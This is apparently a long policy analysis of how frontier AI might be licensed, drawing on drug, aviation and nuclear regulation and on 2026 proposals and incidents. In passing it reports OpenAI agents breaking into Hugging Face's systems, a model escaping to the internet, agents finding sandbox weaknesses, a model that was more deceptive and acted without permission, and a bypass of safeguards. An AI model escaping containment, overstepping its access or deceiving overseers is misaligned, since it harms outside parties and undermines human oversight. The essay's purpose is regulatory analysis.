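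Cimino defends the court requirement by arguing that the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse, but he concedes that the bar must not be so high that nobody can use the power when it is needed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, wants the government to stop the model first and argue in court afterwards, because some AI accidents may be irreversible. He takes the risk of political abuse seriously but thinks Anthropic is putting its business interests first. Events roughly followed his preferred order with Fable in June, though he calls that episode "terrible" and would prefer a formal procedure with a quick route to court.

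Existing safety law lets some agencies act before any review and requires others to go to a judge first. The FAA can suspend a certificate immediately in an emergency, and the holder can then appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board. An official who finds an imminent danger in a factory must ask a federal judge for an order, which the judge can grant for up to five days without first hearing from the employer. Requiring a judge's order therefore need not cause a long delay if a judge is always available and the government already has its evidence.

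How much danger the government must prove may matter more than the order of events. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mowshowitz points out that the incident did not cause $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths. The break-in alone would therefore not have been enough, though the government could have tried to prove that the agents were about to cause harm on that scale. Anthropic's draft would at least let a judge halt a model that a company was using only internally, which Mowshowitz considers a big improvement. Anthropic has promised to revise parts of the draft.

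The House bill carries a larger risk of a mistaken or malicious order. A 45-day provisional order followed by a 90-day final one would keep a model off the market for 135 days, more than a third of a one-year commercial life, unless a court intervened. Congress could combine the two approaches by letting the secretary stop a model for five days and requiring a judge's approval for anything longer.

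## At what stage of development permission is required

Legislators have to decide how early a developer should need permission, because in 2026 AI models broke into outside computer systems while their developers were still training and testing them. A licence that applied only at release would not cover a model that only the developer's own staff can use. Anthropic's draft bill would let a judge halt such a model. Drug companies, aircraft manufacturers and reactor builders all need some permission long before they can sell anything.

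### Permission before the first test

A drug company may make a compound and test it on animals without the FDA's permission. Before giving it to a person, the company must file an investigational new drug application, which contains the animal results, a description of how the company makes the drug, the trial plan and the qualifications of the doctors running the trial. The company can begin after 30 days unless the FDA orders a "clinical hold", which stops the trial until the company has dealt with the agency's objections. An ethics board must also approve the trial. Later trials normally use the same application. The company sends the FDA each new plan and can start once the ethics board agrees, although the FDA can still order a hold.

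Before the first human trial, a regulator can catch only the dangers that animal tests reveal. In 2006, six healthy volunteers in London suffered organ failure after their first dose of TGN1412, an antibody that had seemed safe in monkeys. The British regulator had cleared the trial. All six survived, and because the permission covered only a small trial, the drug did not reach thousands of patients.

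An aircraft manufacturer can test parts on the ground without a certificate, but a prototype normally needs an experimental certificate from the FAA before it flies. For research flights, the manufacturer states the purpose, the expected number of flights and the area they will cover, and supplies drawings of the aircraft. The FAA can inspect the aircraft and ask for any other information it needs to protect the public, and it has no standard period for deciding. The regulations limit the danger mainly by restricting the flights: pilots must stay in an assigned area until they have shown that the aircraft is controllable, must usually avoid densely populated places and may not carry paying passengers. Boeing flew the 737 MAX for more than a year before the FAA certified the design.

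These restrictions do not make test flying safe for the crew. In 2011 a Gulfstream G650 business jet crashed during a take-off test in New Mexico and killed all four people aboard, but nobody on the ground was hurt.

The first major permission for a power reactor, the construction permit, takes much longer to get. A developer can apply with a preliminary design but needs the permit before building the parts of the plant that matter for safety. TerraPower waited almost 22 months for its permit after the NRC formally accepted its application.

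### Where exposure to harm begins

For both drug trials and test flights, a company needs permission when its work starts to expose people to harm. A compound on a laboratory shelf endangers few people, but the law intervenes earlier when a stored substance could cause a disaster. Under a 2002 law, American laboratories need federal approval to possess anthrax or other especially dangerous germs, and the FBI screens the people who handle them.

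The construction permit does not fit this principle, because a half-built reactor contains no fuel and cannot release radiation. The best argument for requiring the permit is that once a company has spent millions on a plant, there will be pressure to let it run. Justice William Douglas made this argument when he dissented from the Supreme Court's decision to restore the Fermi 1 reactor's construction permit.

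A regulator might find it similarly hard to refuse a model that cost $1 billion to train. But a developer can change a model far more cheaply than a utility can move a reactor. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 and still hopes to build later models from the same base, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

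The stronger reason to require permission early for AI is that a model can act while still in development. In reinforcement learning, developers let a model attempt tasks, often with tools that run code or search the web, and reward it for succeeding. A model that escapes its test environment can reach other people's computers before its developer decides to release it. A thief could also copy a finished model from the developer's computers, and staff may use it for months before customers do.

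### The incidents of 2026

The July attack on Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was testing its agents' cyber abilities. OpenAI then stopped research in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools with internet access, and later resumed it in stages. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

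A week after the attack, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described a separate problem with a model trained for long tasks. It reports that the model failed during limited internal use in ways that the existing pre-deployment tests had missed, and that OpenAI paused access to it.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reports that on 20 September another OpenAI model exploited a misconfigured system and got onto the internet. OpenAI halted training of its most capable models until 1 October and now trains them without internet access. Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

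A review at release would have come too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. It might also have added to the danger, because the agents attacked during the kind of test a regulator would probably require. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now leads a research centre at Georgetown University, said the systems can do so many things that it is "quite difficult" to keep testing them in a controlled way (WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026)).

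Release reviews can still catch other problems. In internal tests, OpenAI found that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Both are good reasons to withhold a model from customers, and OpenAI found them early enough to do so.

Requiring permission earlier might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because a regulator could have missed the weakness that OpenAI's own engineers missed. But later tests suggest that a serious search would have found some weaknesses. OpenAI had groups of its own agents try to escape from their restricted environments, and the agents exposed a series of weaknesses. In October, three weeks after training had resumed, METR and the safety group Redwood Research reported several more. A regulator could have required both kinds of search before training began.

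OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already required safeguards during development for any model that reached the "Critical" level of dangerous ability, whether or not the company planned to release it. But on 7 August, weeks after the attack, OpenAI concluded for the first time that a model, Astra, might have reached that level. A capability threshold takes effect only after someone has measured the capability, and measuring it can be dangerous.

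Drug companies avoid some of this danger by testing on animals first. The nearest equivalent in AI is a smaller training run. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold in August while it studied how models behaved at smaller scale. The larger run may still produce something that the smaller ones did not, just as TGN1412 caused reactions in people that it had not caused in animals.

### Staged certification and licences for training

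*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a staged licence based on the FAA's certification of aircraft. A developer planning to use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model would first need a "Training Authorization" from a federal regulator. Its application would have to cover the model's design and data, the training schedule, the safety measures during training and the security of the data centres. The application would also have to include predictions of the model's abilities at several checkpoints, when the developer saves and tests a copy of the unfinished model.

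Suppose a developer predicts that its model will score between 35% and 45% on a hacking test halfway through training, and it scores 60%. The developer would have to revise its later predictions and might have to improve its security. The regulator could pause training if it would probably have refused an application containing the new predictions. Developers would have a reason to predict carefully, because overestimates would commit them to unnecessary safeguards and underestimates could lead the regulator to pause training.

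During training, the regulator and the developer would agree on the requirements for release and how to test whether the model meets them. Since training takes months, this need not delay release much. The developer would run the tests after training, and a board of officials and independent experts would decide whether to allow release.

The predictions are the weakest part of the plan. Developers can use smaller models to estimate how well a larger one will perform overall, but *Certified Safe* acknowledges that particular abilities can appear suddenly. Wide margins of error would keep developers from having to pause constantly, but would make the checkpoints less useful as a warning.

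The proposal's main reason for requiring permission to train a model is the risk that the model will be stolen. It suggests that the law might at first cover only release, then require approval for training once models become more attractive to thieves. After the incidents of 2026, it would make more sense to start with training and testing.

A licence for each training run would also fit current practice poorly. An OpenAI security engineer quoted by InfoCom described thousands of researchers building, changing and testing training environments. No regulator could approve every change. A regulator could instead license the place where the work happens, as the government does for laboratories that keep anthrax, and let developers run any experiment there up to a stated level of danger. *Certified Safe* includes a version of this idea, in which a data centre could get advance approval to train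 models up to a certain security level.

Earlier proposals would have licensed the developer. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed in 2023 that companies seeking licences should have to manage risks, test models before deployment and report incidents. President Biden's executive order that year used the same threshold as *Certified Safe*, 10²⁶ calculations, but required developers only to report their training plans. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

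### Safety cases before training continues

On 28 September 2026, eight days after its model got onto the internet, OpenAI called for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* presents these documents as a step towards safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular setting (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, *Safety cases for frontier AI*, 2024). The British nuclear industry has formally used safety cases since 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*).

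Under OpenAI's guidelines, a member of another team would write a dissenting report on each safety case, and the training team would have to answer it. Senior leaders would then review the case, and any one could veto the run. Training would stop automatically if nobody answered a high-priority alert in time (卜 [Bu Shuqing], *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*).

The dissenting report addresses a known weakness of safety cases. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and 14 people died. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. A colleague assigned to find faults might have challenged that assumption. But both the dissenter and the leaders with a veto work for OpenAI, which wants to train the model.

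This is an internal rule that OpenAI could change at any time. Its wording, that such documents "should be required", does not specify who would require them. Earlier that month, the company had asked for mandatory national safety rules based on models' capabilities (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company has since introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before outside release. By contrast, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that the company's risk process for complying with Californian and European law covers models used only internally in just some cases and for one kind of risk.

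The company admits it will struggle to make these cases as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors, because each new level of ability brings unexpected behaviour. Mowshowitz doubts they would be enough but thinks full implementation would be a large improvement.

Stricter controls on training also cost money. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it monitors. Before the company cut off its models' internet access, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that isolating data centres would in effect mean moving research teams into them. OpenAI instead gave its models a stored copy of parts of the web, so the burden was apparently smaller than he feared. Adler also doubted that the safety gain would justify the burden for a company acting alone. That doubt supports a common rule, since a company would lose less ground if its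 rivals had to isolate their models too.

### State control over research

The main objection to requiring permission early is that it gives officials control over research as well as products. At release, the regulator can test a model and publish the results. Before training there is no model to test, so the regulator has to base any refusal on a prediction, and courts are least willing to question that kind of judgement.

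American research on marijuana shows that the objection is reasonable. For about half a century, only the University of Mississippi could lawfully grow the plant for research. A Massachusetts professor applied to the Drug Enforcement Administration to grow it too, and in 2009 the agency refused, against the recommendation of its own hearing judge. In 2011 the FDA cleared a trial of marijuana for veterans with post-traumatic stress, but the researchers also needed a supply of the drug and further government approvals, and the first patient did not take it until 2017.

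Advocates can reply that officials in all three industries grant early permissions with little interference in research. The FDA's 30-day clearance takes effect if the agency does nothing, and the experimental certificate mainly limits where and how a prototype flies. A commercial reactor's construction permit is demanding, but the Atomic Energy Act requires the NRC to impose only the minimum regulation it needs on research reactors. About 30 of these operate in the United States, mostly at universities.

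The marijuana case suggests avoiding permission that depends on a regulator's view of the "public interest". The FDA had to judge whether the trial was safe enough for its patients, and it let the researchers go ahead. The Drug Enforcement Administration had to judge whether another grower would serve the "public interest", much as the Civil Aeronautics Board had done with airlines.

An AI law could copy the FDA's clearance by requiring developers to describe their containment, monitoring and security 30 days before a large training run. The regulator could stop the run only by giving written reasons based on those safeguards, and could not object to the purpose of the research. Developers spend months preparing a large run, so they could file during that time and often avoid any delay. The regulator would still need the power to pause a run after it starts, because a model can develop unexpected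 abilities during training.

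## What a licence covers: a stated use or a general-purpose model

A regulator can check the containment and security of a training run without knowing what people will later do with the model. But when companies want to sell or operate an aircraft, drug or reactor, regulators approve it for particular conditions. The FDA approves a drug for an indication. The FAA certifies an airliner within limits on its weight, speed and altitude, and decides whether it may fly in icing conditions. The NRC licenses a reactor for one site, where the plant must withstand the local earthquakes and floods, and sets its maximum power. Frontier AI developers, by contrast, sell a model for almost any task a customer can describe in words.

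### Why the indication matters

When a licence covers a stated use, the regulator knows which benefit to compare with which harm. Thalidomide can cause birth defects whatever a patient takes it for. When it was sold as a sedative, patients could take other sedatives instead, so few would have accepted that risk if they had known about it. But in 1998 the FDA approved thalidomide for a painful complication of leprosy, and in 2006 for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. These patients had much more to gain from the drug. The FDA also restricted access by requiring doctors, pharmacists and patients to register, and women who could become pregnant to take regular pregnancy tests.

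The FDA may also approve a drug for one disease and refuse it for another. In 2016 it approved pimavanserin for hallucinations and delusions in people with Parkinson's disease. In 2021 it refused to extend the approval to psychosis in dementia generally. It refused a narrower application for Alzheimer's disease in 2022, after its advisers voted 9 to 3 that the evidence did not show a benefit.

Each of those decisions concerned one group of patients and the trial results for that group. A frontier model's benefits and harms often fall on different people. It may save a programmer an hour and help a stranger grow a pathogen, and a regulator has no single group, like a drug's patients, in which to count both effects. To apply the approval threshold, the regulator would have to estimate the model's total benefit across every use.

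### Off-label prescribing

Once a drug is on sale, American doctors may prescribe it for uses the FDA has not approved. For example, doctors could still prescribe pimavanserin to Alzheimer's patients after the FDA refused to approve it for that use. This practice, called off-label prescribing, is the closest parallel in drug regulation to people using an AI model for tasks its developer did not plan for.

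In *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians*, Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford (2006) estimated that off-label prescribing made up 21% of the use of 160 common drugs in the United States in 2001. They found little or no scientific support for 73% of that off-label use, or about 15% of all use of these drugs.

*Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events in an Adult Population* (Eguale et al., 2016) followed about 46,000 patients in Quebec. About 12% of their prescriptions were off-label, and the rate of harmful side effects was 44% higher for these than for on-label prescriptions. The rate was 54% higher for off-label uses without strong evidence, but not clearly higher for those with it. The quality of the evidence therefore seems to matter more than whether the use is approved.

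Doctors, insurers and courts are the main checks on off-label prescribing. A doctor who prescribes carelessly can lose a malpractice suit or a medical licence. Medicare's drug benefit generally pays for an off-label use only if a recognised reference work supports it. Insurers can also pay for uses the regulator has rejected. Medicare kept paying for the cancer drug Avastin to treat breast cancer after the FDA withdrew its approval for that use in 2011.

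Drug companies may not freely promote drugs for unapproved uses. In 2004 Warner-Lambert agreed to pay $430 million over its promotion of the epilepsy drug gabapentin for other conditions. One was bipolar disorder, for which a trial had found the drug no better than a placebo. The ban has limits, though. In 2012 a federal appeals court overturned, on free-speech grounds, a salesman's conviction for off-label promotion.

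The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) describes doctors and insurers as an important second line of defence, and the equivalents in AI as immature. A doctor or engineer who relies on a model at work has a professional duty to check its answers, but most people who use a chatbot at home don't, and no insurer reviews their requests.

A drug company does not see what a doctor prescribes its product for, but an AI developer that runs a model on its own computers can monitor requests and refuse dangerous ones. The developer loses that control if it publishes the model's weights, because anyone can then run a copy.

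### Carpenter and Ezell's conditions

In 2024, Carpenter and Ezell set out the conditions that make approval regulation work for medicines and asked whether frontier AI met them. They thought the conditions might not yet exist but could develop. Later events have changed some of the answers.

| Condition | Medicines | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable product | A defined molecule | Partly met |
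| Identifiable firms | The company that files the application | Met for the largest developers, but not for everyone who builds on their models |
| Measurable risks | Known injuries, counted in large samples | Not met for catastrophic harm |
| Observable testing | Trials that the FDA knows about in advance | Partly met |
| Enforceability | Few ways to sell an unapproved drug widely | Met for models that domestic developers run themselves |

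Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 show how hard it is to decide what counts as one product. According to the National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, they are the same underlying model, but Mythos has some safeguards removed and went to fewer customers. A regulator could treat them as one product because they have the same abilities, or as two because the public has to defeat Fable's safeguards to use the most dangerous abilities. Later modifications raise the same problem. The FRONTIER Act would count any "substantial modification" towards its threshold of 10²⁶ calculations and, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, give officials 180 days to define the term. *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) reported that the government's voluntary review framework still had no settled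 definition of a frontier model in late July.

The largest developers are easy to identify, but the many companies that build products on their models are harder to supervise. Those companies often lack the expertise and inside information needed to test a model thoroughly. Carpenter and Ezell also suggest that approval regulation may work best in an industry with few firms. Frontier AI would therefore be easier to license if the industry stayed concentrated, an outcome critics fear licensing will cause. But the FDA supervises hundreds of drug companies, so an agency does not need an industry as concentrated as large-airliner manufacturing.

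Measuring the risks has improved least, and Carpenter and Ezell considered it perhaps the most important obstacle. They compared AI red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, to the stress tests that banks ran before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. The break-ins of 2026 gave regulators real incidents to study, but too few to estimate how often a catastrophe would occur.

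In June, the government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious a weakness in Fable's safeguards was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that testers spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that broadly defeats them. The government was apparently worried about a narrower bypass. Anthropic replied that this bypass had exposed only minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. The company had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and there was no published standard for checking it, whereas the FDA and a drug company that disagree about liver injuries can at least count the same injuries.

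Regulators can now observe more of the testing, especially in Europe. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict access to them (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). By comparison, American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, according to figures cited by Carpenter and Ezell. Outside assessors at OpenAI see more than outsiders did in 2024, but only with the company's consent.

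The June episode also showed that a government can quickly stop a model that a domestic company runs itself, since Anthropic announced the shutdown on the day it received the directive. A government cannot recall published weights, so it has to act before they are released. A bill that would put model testing in the Department of Energy would ban any release, including an open-source one, unless the developer complies. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day, according to Biometric Update.

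Foreign developers are harder to regulate. Carpenter and Ezell expected large training runs to be detectable from the computing power they need, but warned that cheaper methods could allow smaller laboratories to enter the field and that looser rules abroad could attract developers. They considered international coordination much more important for AI than for medicines.

### Licensing by capability

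A law could require a licence because of what a model can do rather than what its developer sells it for. Laboratory precautions for handling Ebola similarly depend mainly on the virus and the procedure, not on whether the researcher wants to develop a vaccine or study evolution. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* bases its proposed hazard levels partly on the system biological laboratories use. The Future of Life Institute's proposed *AI Threat Prevention Act*, published on 4 December 2026, would require independent testing before dangerous systems are used or deployed and ban the most dangerous ones.

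Nobody can test a model's abilities before training it, so most proposals start with the amount of computing used to train it. That amount is easy to calculate in advance, but it becomes a worse guide to ability as developers learn to train more capable models with less computing. A regulator could use that amount to decide which models to test and then base the safeguards on the results.

The law would also need a baseline for judging whether a model adds to the danger. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act would count a model's help with a weapon only if that help is "not otherwise publicly available". This seems sensible, since blocking a model does little good if anyone can get the same help elsewhere. But if one developer released a dangerous model, its rivals could argue that theirs added nothing. Anthropic made a similar argument in June, pointing out that OpenAI's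 GPT-5.5 could probably be used in the same way as Fable and was not under export controls (Fortune, 2026). Congress could require each model to be compared with what people could do without any frontier model, so that the least careful developer doesn't set the standard.

### Separate licences for models and applications

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a proposal from a group that campaigns against superintelligent AI, would separate approval of a model from approval of its uses. It has three licences:

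- A training licence for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold.
- A compute licence for data centres able to perform more than 10¹⁷ calculations a second, which would have to track their hardware and identify their customers.
- An application licence for anyone developing a product with a licensed model, who would have to declare its purpose and sector.

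A data centre at the limit for a compute licence would need 10²⁵ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁸ seconds, or more than three years, to reach the training threshold. The compute licence would therefore cover many centres that could not train such a model alone in a reasonable time, though several together could.

The application licence is the closest equivalent to a drug's indication. Applications similar to ones already licensed would get automatic approval if they did not significantly increase the model's abilities, although they might still need approval from a regulator in their own sector. Automatic approval would spare the agency from reviewing an enormous number of products, but it would often make the licence little more than a registration.

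Reactor licensing is a precedent for dividing approval this way. When the NRC certifies a design in advance, the certification specifies the conditions the design is suitable for, including the strongest earthquake. A utility then has to show that its site falls within those limits. An AI regulator would find it harder to state the limits of a base model. It could record which tests the model had passed, but it could not easily tell a hospital software company whether those results would hold for the company's product.

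Many people who disagree about whether to license models still want regulators to review particular uses. The AI Now Institute thinks FDA methods translate best to applications, where a regulator can check safety and effectiveness for a known purpose. It considers the problem of listing every possible harm from a base model "potentially intractable". Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop, in the Tech Policy Press interview *An FDA for AI?* (2023), wanted a central body to review general-purpose models and existing regulators to review the applications built on them. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, is cautious about new rules and would by default apply existing laws within each sector.

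ControlAI objects that a company could develop a dangerous general-purpose model and seek approval for only one narrow use. A medical regulator might check the model's diagnoses thoroughly and never test whether it could attack a power grid. This is a good reason to have some review of the model itself. ControlAI also wants to ban AI that improves other AI or surpasses human intelligence in general tasks. But a ban on self-improvement would depend heavily on its definitions. Lorica asks, for example, whether it would cover a coding agent that improves a training pipeline.

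The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes regulating large developers as companies, because models and their uses change quickly. Airlines already need their own operating certificates as well as certified aircraft. Approval of a company can cover its next model without a new definition of the product, but a well-run company can still train a dangerous model. Carnegie does not propose this as the only form of AI regulation.

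### The European Union's division

The EU AI Act has separate rules for uses and for general-purpose models. Suppose a company supplies a tool for screening job applicants that it built on another developer's general-purpose model. The developer must follow the rules for general-purpose models, and the company will have to follow the rules for high-risk uses.

The rules for models took effect first. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says that since August 2025 developers have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training material. The act also presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses systemic risk, and the model's developer must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover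 or €15 million. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November.

The rules for high-risk uses have been delayed until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and education, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. Legal 500 attributes the delay to missing technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. Regulating by use therefore has its own difficulties, because each field needs its own standards and officials who understand the field.

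Suppliers of most of the listed high-risk systems will assess their own compliance, and developers of general-purpose models do not need a licence before release, so neither part of the act works like FDA approval. The Commission can restrict a general-purpose model, but the developer can usually release it first.

A new European ban addresses unplanned uses more directly. Since 2 December 2026 it has been illegal to supply AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that the ban applies if a system is intended to produce such material, or if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the supplier lacks adequate safeguards. The ability to produce it is not enough on its own. A supplier is therefore responsible for predictable misuse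 even if it never advertised that use. The same test could apply to weapons, although regulators would find it much harder to check whether safeguards against rare misuse were adequate.

### Whether generality defeats the precedent

Critics can argue that the FDA is a poor precedent because a model has many uses. When the FDA refused to approve pimavanserin for Alzheimer's disease, patients with Parkinson's disease kept access to it. But when the government restricted Fable over a cybersecurity concern, customers also could no longer use it for writing, translation and ordinary programming. Fortune reported that Anthropic objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Businesses that had built Fable into their own systems also faced interruptions, according to the National Law Review.

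This cost is serious but smaller than the model's total value. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so customers lost only the difference in value between Fable and the best alternative. If 200 million people each valued that difference at $2 a month, a month without Fable would cost them $400 million. The loss would be larger if the regulator blocked every new model at once.

The argument is also weaker against aviation and nuclear power. The FAA and the NRC mainly assess whether an airliner or a reactor is safe enough. They do not consider why passengers are travelling or what people will do with the electricity. Refusing an airliner or a reactor prevents all of its uses, yet neither agency has to add up the value of those uses first.

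Advocates can apply the same approach to AI by limiting a licence to a few catastrophic risks, just as Anthropic's draft bill limits the power to halt a model to such risks. If Congress set a fixed limit for those risks, a regulator would not need to judge the value of the model's poetry or tax advice. The FRONTIER Act only partly follows this approach, because its verifiers would weigh a model's benefits against its risks and so would have to consider every other use.

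The AI Now Institute would object to leaving out benefits, because it thinks regulators should evaluate safety and effectiveness together. The two positions are compatible if a central regulator limits the catastrophic risk a model may pose and sector regulators weigh benefits for particular applications.

The comparison with aircraft and reactors is weakest for deliberate misuse. Those industries' design rules deal mainly with accidents, whereas much of the danger from a model comes from what a customer wants to do with it. After hijackers used airliners as weapons in September 2001, the US government tightened passenger screening and required stronger cockpit doors, but it did not withdraw the aircraft's type certificates. An AI regulator could similarly require checks on users and stronger safeguards before it considered refusing to license a model.

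Even a narrow licence would affect some good uses, because finding software flaws helps both defenders and attackers. A regulator could allow approved security teams full access and require safeguards for everyone else, much as the FDA restricted thalidomide to registered doctors and patients. Anthropic already divides access to Mythos and Fable similarly. But Anthropic suspects no model can yet resist every jailbreak, so the regulator would still have to decide how often the safeguards may fail.

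## Changes, monitoring and withdrawal after approval

Regulators approve a particular version of a product, but manufacturers keep changing it, sometimes for decades. Users also find faults that the tests missed. A licensing law must therefore specify which changes need new permission and how the regulator can withdraw a product that turns out to be dangerous. AI makes both tasks harder because a developer can update a model overnight without changing its name.

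### Which changes need new permission

The FDA grades changes to an approved drug by how much they could affect its safety or effectiveness. *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), sets out the grades. A company needs approval before it sells a drug with a major change, such as a new mix of inactive ingredients. For a moderate change, it notifies the agency and can sell the changed drug after 30 days unless the agency objects. It can make some changes as soon as the FDA receives the notice. These include adding a stronger safety warning, because waiting would leave patients uninformed. It reports minor changes, such as removing a dye, once a year.

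For aircraft, the main issue is which edition of the safety rules applies. Under the "changed-product rule", eCFR's *Designation of applicable regulations*, a manufacturer that alters a certified aircraft must normally show that the change and every area it affects meet the current rules. It can use older rules if the FAA finds that the change is not "significant", or that complying with the current rules would add little safety or be impractical. A change is automatically significant if it alters the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or invalidates the assumptions behind the original certification.

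Even after a significant change, the unaffected parts of the aircraft can stay under the older rules. The whole aircraft has to meet current rules only when a change is so extensive that the FAA would need to repeat almost its entire investigation. The manufacturer must then apply for a new type certificate, under eCFR's *Changes requiring a new type certificate*.

A reactor's owner makes the first decision itself. Its licence relies on a safety analysis report, which describes the plant and the accidents it can withstand. Under section 50.59 of the NRC's rules, eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, the owner compares each proposed change with that report. It needs a licence amendment if the change would do any of the following:

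- cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency or consequences of an accident or equipment malfunction that the report covers (four separate criteria);
- make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new result;
- exceed or alter a design limit for the barriers that hold in radioactive material;
- depart from the report's methods of calculation.

The owner also needs an amendment if the change affects the technical specifications in its licence. Otherwise it records its reasons, makes the change and sends the NRC a summary at least every two years. An owner has good reason to prefer making a change without an amendment, because contested amendments usually follow a 12-month schedule, according to Campbell.

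### New products presented as modifications

Southern California Edison used the 50.59 procedure to replace the steam generators at its San Onofre nuclear plant, starting in 2009. In a steam generator, hot radioactive water flows through thousands of thin tubes and boils the clean water around them. The NRC did not review the new design in advance. In 2012 a tube leaked, and the NRC reported unusual wear after the equivalent of only 1.7 years at full power in one reactor and one year in the other. World Nuclear News' *NRC overlooked San Onofre steam generator problem* reports that the agency blamed vibration caused by changes to the design. Edison closed both reactors permanently in 2013.

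Edison admitted that it chose this route to avoid a fuller review, according to a trade journal cited by Fairewinds, a consultancy whose analysis was distributed by an anti-nuclear campaign group. The NRC inspector general's *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014) later examined whether a fuller review would have found the fault. A former senior NRC official told the investigators that it might have, according to Utility Dive. Nobody can be sure, because the reviewers could have missed what the designers missed. The NRC (2015) afterwards listed 17 actions to improve its oversight, including better assurance that owners comply with 50.59.

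A manufacturer can also avoid full review by making a long series of small changes. The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* explains that the agency adopted its changed-product rule in 2000 because companies were launching fewer completely new designs and making more changes to old ones. The 737 MAX, for example, was approved as a change to a design first certified in 1967.

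Suppose the FAA required a new certificate for any weight increase above 10% (the real rule has no such figure). A manufacturer could make five successive increases of 8% without a new certificate and end up with an aircraft 47% heavier than the original. If the FAA instead measured each change from the original design, the second would bring the total to 17% and exceed the limit.

In the FAA's *Changed Product Rule Recommendations* (2022), an international group of regulators proposed measuring changes from the original design. A manufacturer could use a later version as its starting point only if it had shown that the whole of that version met the rules in force at the time. Congress had also wanted the FAA to consider an age limit beyond which nobody could amend a type certificate. MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, advised against the limit, and the regulators reached the same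 view. An age limit would be simple to enforce, but it could discourage manufacturers from improving old aircraft. MITRE suggested identifying the most safety-critical rules and allowing fewer exceptions to them.

The FAA then asked a committee made up largely of manufacturers and trade associations to work out the details. In July 2026, more than five years after Congress ordered the review, FAA's *Changed Product Rule (CPR) Aviation Rulemaking Committee (ARC) Addendum to Final Report* (2026) was still recommending definitions of basic terms. The committee also recommended that the FAA ignore later revisions of the safety rules when deciding whether a change is significant. That would make decisions more predictable, but would probably also make old designs easier to amend.

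The substantial-equivalence route for medical devices has a similar weakness. The FDA used it to clear DePuy's ASR XL artificial hip in 2005 without a clinical trial. In 2010 the company recalled its ASR hips after too many patients needed repeat surgery. By then surgeons had implanted about 93,000 worldwide.

An AI developer could exploit a weak rule on modifications by releasing many updates, each only slightly more capable than the one before. To prevent this, the regulator could compare each update with the last version it had fully tested.

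### Changes approved in advance

Developers of medical AI often want to retrain their software on new data, and applying for approval of each update would be slow. In December 2022 Congress let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The company can then make the changes described in the plan without applying again. These plans are the closest existing precedent for licensing AI that changes frequently.

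The FDA's December 2024 guidance recommends that a plan have three parts. The first lists the specific changes the company intends to make. The second explains how the company will collect data, retrain the software, test it and release the update, with the pass marks fixed in advance. The third assesses the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

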